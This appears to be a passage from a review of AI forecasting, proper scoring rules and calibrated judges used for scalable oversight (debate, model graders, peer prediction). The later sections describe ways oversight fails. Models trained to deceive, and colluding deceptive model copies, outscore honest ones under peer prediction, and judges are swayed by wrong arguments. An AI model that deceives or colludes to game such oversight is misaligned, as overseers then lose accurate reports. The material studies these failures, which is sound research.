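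Copying the crowd is hard to beat. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* used 400 past ForecastBench questions to compare leading methods with a baseline that had no language model. The baseline took the crowd's estimate for market questions and a historical frequency for dataset questions. Only the paper's own method beat it by a significant margin overall.

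The leaderboard now converts the adjusted score to a Brier Index, where 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. (One minus the square root of the Brier score has these three values. By that formula, a Brier score of 0.081 is about 72%.)

The adjustment assumes that one number describes how hard a question is for every forecaster. A question about next month's share prices may be easy for a program that can read the whole price history but hard for a person who has only an hour to work on it. No single $d_j$ would then be right for both. Raw Brier scores from different question sets are not comparable, because even a perfect forecaster scores worse on less predictable events.

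### AI systems against human forecasters

The most direct comparison comes from FutureEval, Metaculus's AI benchmark, where bots and paid Pro Forecasters answer the same questions at the same time. When it launched the benchmark in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could overtake the Pros by mid-2027. For the spring tournament, Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer, so that luck on the shared questions would not determine which bots were chosen. On yes-or-no questions, it compared the bot team's median forecast with the median forecast of ten Pros, whose forecasts the bots could not see. The bot team's head-to-head score is a peer score calculated against only the Pro team, so a negative score means that the bots did worse.

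| Season | Bot team's average score | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% lower. The spring result is based on 99 shared questions and has a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. This interval excludes a gap as large as the one in 2025 but allows for a modest lead by either side.

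The bots still depend on having their forecasts combined. In spring, nine of the ten Pros individually beat every individual bot, and in summer four of the ten did. Adding more bots does not improve the combined forecast, though. Wilson reports that the combined forecast of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. The builders' tools and methods also seem to matter. Metaculus ran its own bots, which pair a standard model with a news search and one fixed prompt, and none of them reached the spring top ten.

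ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101. In a later post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the institute put the gap at 0.017 and extrapolated that it would close in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

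By July 2026 the gap had probably closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though this doesn't prove they were equally accurate. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the best system, from the start-up Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system combines several models with a search for recent news. It was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which often concern one-off events and give less advantage to a program that can process a lot of data.

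The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024 and answered none of the questions that the newest models did, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes this objection, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepts that its extrapolation grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. One superforecaster quoted in its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with enough AI entries, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by chance. If 20 slightly weaker systems each had an independent 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

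On the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters. A mistake in the human estimate could explain this more easily than luck of that kind, because every entry is compared with the same figure. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should answer the question better than more statistical analysis of the old forecasts. Until then, FutureEval's live results are the stronger evidence, and they also suggest near parity.

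Results from the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs placed second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting firm Preseen, compares the Cup results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

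All these contests use questions that resolve soon, because a scoring rule can't grade a forecast before the outcome is known. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on such questions and asks how far the skill extends. A forecast for 2050 can't be scored for decades. A conditional forecast ("if this party wins, will the market fall?") can be scored only if the condition comes true, and tests about a year earlier had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. A causal forecast compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes. To study causal forecasts, the Institute's researchers are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows.

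Astral Codex Ten also observes that human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress. Errors on that subject tend to be correlated, so a hundred questions about it may amount to only a few independent tests.

### One model trained under five rules

A developer who trains a forecaster with a proper scoring rule has to choose which rule to use as the reward. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that choice matters. Three of the paper's five authors work for Lightning Rod Labs, a forecasting company whose software produced the questions. The other two, Ville Satopää and Philip Tetlock, are academics.

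The dataset had 8,041 yes-or-no questions about news events between July 2024 and January 2026, from elections to sport. The model received summaries of news published before a cutoff date and forecast what would happen 7 to 90 days ahead. A separate program settled each question from later news. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 7,076 of the questions and tested it on the other 965, with five forecasts per question. They used GRPO but left out its division by the standard deviation, which distorts proper rewards.

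The runs differed only in the reward. Besides the logarithmic, Brier and spherical rules, the researchers tried two from the family that Buja and colleagues described, in which a weight function sets how much errors count at each probability. The weight of the Beta(2,8) rule peaks at 0.125, and that of Beta(8,8) is concentrated around 0.5. The last row of the table, added for reference, shows the score for a constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of test questions that resolved "yes".

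| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | ECE | AUROC | Tokens per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |
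| Constant forecast | −0.598 | 0.204 | 0 | 0.5 | |

Training with each of the five rewards lowered the Brier score by a statistically significant amount. The untrained model beat the constant forecast by 0.018, and training on the Brier reward roughly doubled that margin to 0.039. Calibration improved more than discrimination. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell by more than half under the logarithmic reward, while AUROC rose by less than 0.03 under any reward.

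The models trained with the two best-known rewards, logarithmic and Brier, each had the best score on the measure used to train it. But their Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, and the 95% interval for either model's improvement over the untrained model is about 0.02 wide, so this pattern may be due to chance.

When Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds each, the logarithmic reward now had the better average Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662) as well as the better log score, and the average AUROC was identical. Its average ECE was also lower (0.043 against 0.066), but one of its three runs had an ECE of 0.063, no better than some runs with the Brier reward. When the researchers instead counted a single forecast per question, Beta(2,8) had the best log score, Brier score and ECE of all the rewards. The other three rewards had only one training run each, so their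 rankings could easily change.

### Bias, information and noise

Two models can have the same Brier score for different reasons. Satopää, Tetlock and others introduced the bias-information-noise (BIN) analysis in 2021 to separate these reasons. It assumes that every event has a hidden number, drawn from a bell curve, and happens if that number is above a threshold. The forecaster works from a separate hidden signal. Bias is a shift in the signal that makes forecasts too high or too low on average. Information is how closely the signal moves with the event's hidden number. Noise is movement in the signal that is unrelated to the event, for example when a model gives a different forecast each time it reads the same question.

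Turtel and colleagues estimated the three quantities for each model and how much each quantity contributed to the improvement over the untrained model. The figures are percentages of the Brier score that the BIN model estimates for the untrained model. A negative figure means that training made that quantity worse.

| Training reward | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
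| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 | 9.95 |
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 | 9.89 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 | 8.13 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 | 8.89 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 | 5.84 |

Lower bias is the largest item in every row. The trained models state low probabilities much more often than the untrained one did, and only 27% of the training questions resolved "yes". Part of what the models learned may be that questions of this sort usually resolve "no". This improves forecasts on similar questions but could worsen them on a set where most answers are "yes".

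The logarithmic and Brier rewards produced almost the same total improvement, and lower bias accounts for about 60% of each. Most of the rest came from steadier forecasts under the logarithmic reward and from better use of the evidence under the Brier reward. This difference held in the repeat runs. Across three seeds, the Brier reward gained 2.46 points more than the logarithmic reward from information, but 2.28 less from reducing noise and 1.19 less from reducing bias. Three runs are few for a general claim about the rules, and the analysis assumes the bell-curve model is roughly right.

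Another possible explanation is that the model with the Brier reward extracted more information because it reasoned for longer. It wrote more than twice as many tokens per forecast as the model with the logarithmic reward. Nobody has yet compared the rules with reasoning of equal length.

If the difference is real, a developer who can run a model many times per question might prefer the Brier reward, and one who acts on single forecasts might prefer the logarithmic reward, because averaging several forecasts removes noise but can't add information. Taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1648 to 0.1610 for the model trained with the Brier reward, and from 0.1653 to 0.1627 for the model trained with the logarithmic reward.

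### Why rules with the same optimum teach different things

Under all five rules the best report is the true probability, but GRPO compares only the forecasts that the model writes during training, which may not include it. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.10 and the model writes 0.02 and 0.20. On average, 0.20 scores better under the logarithmic rule, by 0.048, because 0.02 is too low by a factor of five. Under the Brier score, 0.02 does better, by 0.0036, because it is closer to 0.10. Unless the model also writes 0.10, which would score best under both rules, the two rules push its forecasts in opposite directions.

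The rules also differ in where on the probability scale they penalize errors most. The next table shows the expected score a forecaster loses by reporting a probability that is 0.05 too high.

| Rule | States 0.10 when the probability is 0.05 | States 0.55 when the probability is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.0167 | 0.0050 |
| Brier | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0000013 | 0.0038 |

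Beta(8,8) penalizes an error near one half almost 3,000 times as heavily as the same error near zero, so it gives the model almost no reward for distinguishing a 5% risk from a 10% one. Most of the events in this dataset did not happen, which probably explains why that reward improved calibration least. With unlimited training and a flexible enough network, even a tiny incentive would eventually have its effect, but in 200 training steps, with the same weights used for every question, the model improves mainly where the reward changes most.

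The researchers did not tune the training settings separately for each scoring rule, so a rule that did badly might do better with, say, a different learning rate. They also clipped all forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which limited the worst possible logarithmic score to −6.9. The experiment therefore can't show how a model would respond to the unlimited penalties of the unclipped rule.

### Outcomes or market prices as the target

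Other researchers have changed the target instead of the rule. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis, starts from the problem that a single outcome is a noisy teacher. A model that gives a fair die a 1/6 chance of landing on six has made the best possible forecast, but if a six comes up, a rival response that said 1 gets the higher reward. Levy therefore rewarded the model for matching the price $m$ on Polymarket, a prediction market:

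$$m\ln p + (1-m)\ln(1-p)$$

This is the expected logarithmic score of someone who believes $m$, so the best report is the market price itself.

Levy used the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, each with a short summary of online information. After training, the very small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B came closer to the market prices than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. This comparison measures agreement with the market rather than accuracy about events, and a model trained with this reward can at best reproduce the market, including its mistakes. The summaries also came from a system with internet access, so some may have mentioned betting odds.

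To isolate the effect of noise, Levy took arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. In one version, Levy rewarded the model for giving the exact answer, and in another for predicting a single random draw that came out as 100 with that chance and 0 otherwise. Of two runs on random draws, one nearly matched training on exact answers, and the other did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

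Besides noise, the training algorithm may partly explain why market prices looked better than outcomes as targets. Levy describes the original form of GRPO, which divides rewards by their standard deviation. As the previous section showed, this division pushes forecasts towards 0 or 1 when the target is a single outcome. It doesn't do so when the target is a probability, because the forecast with the smallest KL divergence from the target then always ranks first.

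Turtel and colleagues' results fit this reading, since they left out the division, trained on outcomes alone and improved the model under every rule. But they also used a model about 80 times larger and 14 times as many questions, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the cause. A direct test would train the same model on the same questions, once with each target and without the division, and score both versions against what happened. Training on outcomes would have one clear advantage, because a model that learns from them can become more accurate than the market.

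## Rewarding the judges of AI systems for calibrated verdicts

Much of what AI systems write can't be checked against a public outcome such as an inflation figure, so a person or another model has to judge whether a proof is sound or an answer is right. Judges usually give only a verdict, which hides how sure they are. A judge who thinks an answer has a 55% chance of being right and one who thinks it has a 99% chance both say "correct". If judges gave probabilities, a developer could send answers rated 55% to an expert and accept those rated 99%.

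Where the truth is known, the logarithmic rule can score the judge's probabilities directly. Confidence reward hacking is not a problem because the judge did not write the answer.

### A debate experiment with scored judges

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used this kind of score with human judges. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The judge, who had not read the story, saw one right and one wrong answer. Two debaters who had read it each defended one of the answers and could show the judge short, verified quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer, then either stopped or asked for another round. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser, who had a 50% chance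 of being assigned the wrong answer.

The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability the judge gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Base-2 logarithms only change the scale, so that a judge who says 0.5 scores −1.

The penalty does not affect which probability the judge should state. Once the judge has stopped, $0.05\,t$ is the same for every report, so it cancels when we compare two of them. An honest report still beats any other by the KL divergence, and the rule stays strictly proper. Michael and colleagues also claim that judges have no reason to misreport their beliefs in earlier rounds. This seems too strong, because the debaters see those probabilities and only the last one is scored. A judge who is 95% sure could announce 60% to make the debaters work harder.

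The penalty affects when a judge should stop. A judge with belief $q$ expects a score of minus the entropy of $q$, so another round is worth the penalty if it will lower the entropy by more than 0.05 on average. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 because a judge at 90% would gain from continuing even if confidence rose by only 2 percentage points. Going from 0.90 to 0.92 does raise the expected score by 0.067, but a judge who could foresee that rise should already report 0.92. A judge can only expect the next round to move the belief either up or down, and the table assumes that both movements are equally likely.

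| Belief now | Belief after another round | Expected gain before the penalty | Worth 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.029 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.3 or 0.7 | 0.119 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.85 or 0.95 | 0.021 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.82 or 0.98 | 0.058 | Yes |

The researchers collected 413 sessions, some of them with GPT-4 as the debaters or the adviser. All the judges were human.

| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average score | ECE of final probabilities |
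|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference between 84% and 74% is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging). With GPT-4, debate had no advantage.

Judges were overconfident in every setting when they stated 90% or more. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. Such mistakes lowered their average scores. If the judges of human debates had picked the same answers and always said 84%, they would have averaged −0.63 before the penalty. The penalty for rounds lowered their average score by at most 0.14, so with the probabilities they actually gave, they averaged −0.75 or worse before the penalty. Judges of human consultancies were right 74%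 of the time, but even without the penalty they scored below −1, the score for saying 50% every time.

The incentive was weak because judges were paid by the hour regardless of their scores, which counted only towards a leaderboard of averages. The screen also showed judges the score they would get for each possible outcome. In the urn experiments described earlier, this kind of display pulled people's reports towards 50%. There was no comparison group judging without the logarithmic rule, so the experiment cannot show whether the rule improved calibration.

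The debaters had a leaderboard too, but their score was $\log_2$ of the probability that the judge gave to the answer they were defending. If the judge ended at 0.8 for the right answer, its defender scored −0.32 and the opponent −2.32. This score uses the same logarithm but rewards persuasion. The debaters are not reporting a belief, so propriety gives them no reason to be truthful. If anything keeps a debater honest, it is an opponent who can expose a lie. Without an opponent, dishonest human advisers deceived the judge 40% of the time.

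### Model judges in later debates

Human judges are slow and expensive, and later experiments mostly replaced them with language models. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran nine tasks in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued and models of equal or lower ability judged. They graded the judges' answers by accuracy, not by a strictly proper rule for probabilities. Judges were more accurate on all nine tasks with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Debate also improved on asking the judge the question directly when only the debaters could read the source article, but elsewhere the results were mixed. When the adviser in consultancy could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. They noticed wrong choices more often in debate.

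Accuracy can also be a poor guide to the value of an oversight method, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out. Suppose the judge simply believes whatever the stronger model says. Current models usually argue for the right answer when they are free to choose, so the judge would be very accurate while providing no oversight at all. The benchmark instead measures how much an agent gains by arguing for the truth, which it calls the agent score difference:

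$$\ln p_{\text{true}} - \ln p_{\text{false}}$$

Here $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after an agent has argued for it, and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the probability it gives to the false answer after an agent has argued for that. The two come from separate conversations, so they need not sum to 1. If the judge believes a truthful agent with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference in log probabilities is $\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.6 \approx 0.29$, so arguing for the truth is rewarded slightly more.

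Although the formula contains logarithmic scores, it would be a bad reward for the judge. Suppose agents argue for true and false answers equally often, and the judge thinks the answer now under discussion has a chance $q$ of being true. Stating $p$ adds $\ln p$ to the measure if the answer is true and subtracts $\ln p$ if it is false, so the expected contribution is

$$(2q-1)\ln p$$

For any $q$ above one half, this is highest at $p = 1$, so the incentive to exaggerate is the same as under the linear rule. However, the measure is meant for comparing oversight methods, and nobody used it to reward the judge.

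The experiments used negative Brier scores instead of logarithmic ones to avoid infinite values. They also scored the judge's own probabilities separately with a proper rule, but only as a measurement. Debate scored best on both measures. Consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suspect that talking to the adviser made the judge easier to manipulate. The demonstration used 100 school mathematics questions and one small judge, GPT-4o mini.

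Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) returned to plain verdicts in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers graded the verdicts by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions but is not a proper scoring rule. Adding the critic improved this measure by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Five pairs are too few to establish a general pattern, but in this study the critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them.

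In the successful pairs, the critic mainly led the judge to approve fewer wrong solutions, with the rate of such approvals falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. If the verdict is used as a training reward, each wrong approval teaches the model to repeat a mistake.

### Calibrating model graders

Other researchers have worked on the grader's own probabilities. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges, using the Brier score and log loss as well as ECE, and found overconfidence.

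One remedy estimates the judge's confidence from its internal activity, without changing the judge. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) studied models that compare two responses and pick the better one. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values at its last token, to predict whether the verdict was right, using the Brier score as the loss. The table gives the expected calibration error for two of their judges. For "Vote", the judge answered ten times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed.

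| Test set | Llama 70B, stated | Llama 70B, vote | Llama 70B, probe | Qwen 32B, stated | Qwen 32B, vote | Qwen 32B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| Human preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench (new to the probe) | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench (new to the probe) | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

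The probe had much lower calibration error than stated confidence on the first three sets, but higher error on RewardBench. The judges are right more often on RewardBench, so a judge that always claims to be nearly certain looks well calibrated there, while the more cautious probe looks underconfident. Low calibration error alone doesn't show that the probe can separate good verdicts from bad, because an uninformative grader could also achieve it. But the verdicts in which the probe had most confidence were more accurate than those in which the judge stated most confidence, which suggests that the probe does separate them.

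Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, went a step further and trained another model on a grader's probabilities. If 80% of the answers that receive a reward of 0.8 are right, the average reward for those answers is the same as an answer key would give. Their grader, built by their company FuturixAI, reads a mathematics problem and a solution and gives a probability $p$ that the final answer is correct. They then adjusted it with

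$$\ln\frac{r}{1-r} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b$$

choosing $a$ and $b$ by maximum likelihood, which means the lowest log loss, on 1,024 labelled answers from other models. After that they froze the grader and used $r$ as the reward for Qwen3-1.7B.

| Reward | Accuracy on MATH500 after training | Grader's ECE | Grader's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 72.2% | | |
| Random | 72.8% | | |
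| Ordinary judge of the same size, also adjusted | 75.5% | 0.141 | 0.106 |
| Calibrated grader | 76.8% | 0.074 | 0.077 |
| Answer key | 76.9% | | |

The calibration figures come from the 25,600 answers the model wrote during each training run, so the grader stayed fairly well calibrated on a model it had never seen. It is less clear whether its better calibration helped the trained model. The 1.3-point gap between the two judges was not significant (p = 0.16), each reward was used in only one training run, and testing the same model twice could change its accuracy by a point.

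The grader's calibration also depended on the mix of answers. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems the model usually failed, the grader gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. On programming tasks, 74% of the solutions it rated above 0.9 before the adjustment were right. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a grader that reads code without running it cannot detect the unusual input on which the program fails.

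### Scoring a judge against fallible labels

Rewarding a judge this way requires knowing which answers are right. For essays, advice or difficult research, there may be only human labels. A judge scored against those labels learns to predict them, just as pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write.

Suppose labellers approve 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a judge believes an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, the chance that a labeller will approve it is

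$$r = 0.95\,q + 0.30\,(1-q)$$

and a proper rule rewards the judge for stating $r$. A judge who is 98% sure that an answer is wrong does best to state 0.31, with an expected logarithmic score of −0.62. Reporting 0.02, the judge's actual belief that the answer is right, has an expected score of −1.24.

If the two approval rates were known and the same for every answer, we could recover the belief from the report as $q = (r-0.30)/0.65$. In practice, labellers are probably more likely to approve a wrong answer if it is well written. The judge can then improve its score by learning what impresses labellers, and no single formula can recover its belief from its report.

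Several methods for calibrating model judges use human labels as the standard. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) learns a mapping from the judge's scores to human scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human verdicts as the truth when estimating how often a model judge wrongly accepts or rejects an answer. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) lets the judge decline uncertain cases and guarantees, with high confidence, that its error rate on the rest stays below a chosen limit. The guarantee relies on human labels, so if people share a blind spot, the judge can have it too and still meet the limit.

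The debate experiment had a mild version of this problem. Michael and colleagues asked judges to predict which answer the question's writer had marked as correct, so some debates were about what the writer was thinking. They estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that even a judge who understood the story perfectly would agree with the marked answer only about 92.5% of the time.

### Peer prediction

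Peer prediction needs no labels. It pays a person according to how much their report helps predict someone else's report on the same question.

Suppose Nora and Omar each read an answer and privately form an opinion on whether it is correct. Let $P(b \mid a)$ be the probability that Omar's opinion is $b$ when Nora's is $a$, and $P(b)$ the probability before anyone knows Nora's. If Nora reports $a'$ and Omar reports $b$, she is paid

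$$\ln P(b \mid a') - \ln P(b)$$

Assume that Omar is honest. Nora's true opinion is $a$, so she expects his report to follow $P(b \mid a)$, and her expected payment is

$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\ln P(b \mid a') \;-\; \sum_b P(b \mid a)\ln P(b)$$

Nora's report does not appear in the second sum. The first sum is an expected logarithmic score, where she believes $P(b \mid a)$ and in effect announces $P(b \mid a')$. By Gibbs' inequality, this score is highest when the two distributions are equal, as they are when she reports honestly. A false report lowers it by the KL divergence between them. The same argument applies to Omar if Nora is honest. Neither can gain by being the only one to lie, so honesty is an equilibrium.

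For example, suppose Nora and Omar each consider half of all answers correct, and they agree 80% of the time. Nora scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 when her report matches Omar's and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 when it doesn't. Her expected score per answer is 0.193 if she reports honestly and −0.639 if she always reports the opposite of what she thinks.

Honesty is an equilibrium, but so is saying "correct" every time without reading. If Omar does this, Nora's best response is to do the same. They then match on every answer and earn 0.470 each, more than twice what they would earn by reporting honestly.

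One defence is to take the probabilities from a third party, the expert, who is paid by the logarithmic rule for predicting people's reports. An expert who learned that Omar always says "correct" would give that report a probability of 1 whether or not they saw Nora's report, so Nora would earn nothing. But if Nora and Omar both always said the opposite of what they thought, their reports would predict each other exactly as well as honest ones, and they would earn the same 0.193. The payment also rewards shared misconceptions as if they were true, for example when both sincerely mistake long answers for good ones.

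Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied the method to language models. Several models answer a question, and a small model acts as the expert. The expert calculates the log probability of one model's answer with and without seeing a second model's answer, and the increase is the second model's score. The researchers state that if everyone shares the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives higher scores. They also prove an approximate version for beliefs that differ, provided the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough. But the experts in the experiments were fixed models that were not rewarded for their predictions, so the experiments lacked the defence against uninformative answers.

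In one test, the researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with higher peer-prediction scores. This recovered most of the model's lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million weights. Asking a judge with 7 billion weights to rate the answers worked less well.

Larger experts did not improve the scores. The next table shows the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness, for peer prediction and for a model that simply rates the answer.

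| Weights of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 500 million | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to get better scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong expert can already predict what the other models will say, while a weak one depends on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer does more damage. They note that correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low. Scores averaged over whole subjects had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, but this varied from 0.82 in biology to −0.56 in general knowledge. They recommend choosing the expert by testing candidates on questions with known answers. This is sensible, but it requires some of the labels the method was meant to replace, and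 an expert that works on those questions may fail on others.

The other equilibria are a practical problem too. In a test with four copies of Llama 3.1 8B and an expert with 7 billion weights, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. With a much smaller expert, honest copies mostly scored better, although the results were mixed when three of the four copies were deceptive. The paper's theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and the paper leaves protection against collusion to future research.
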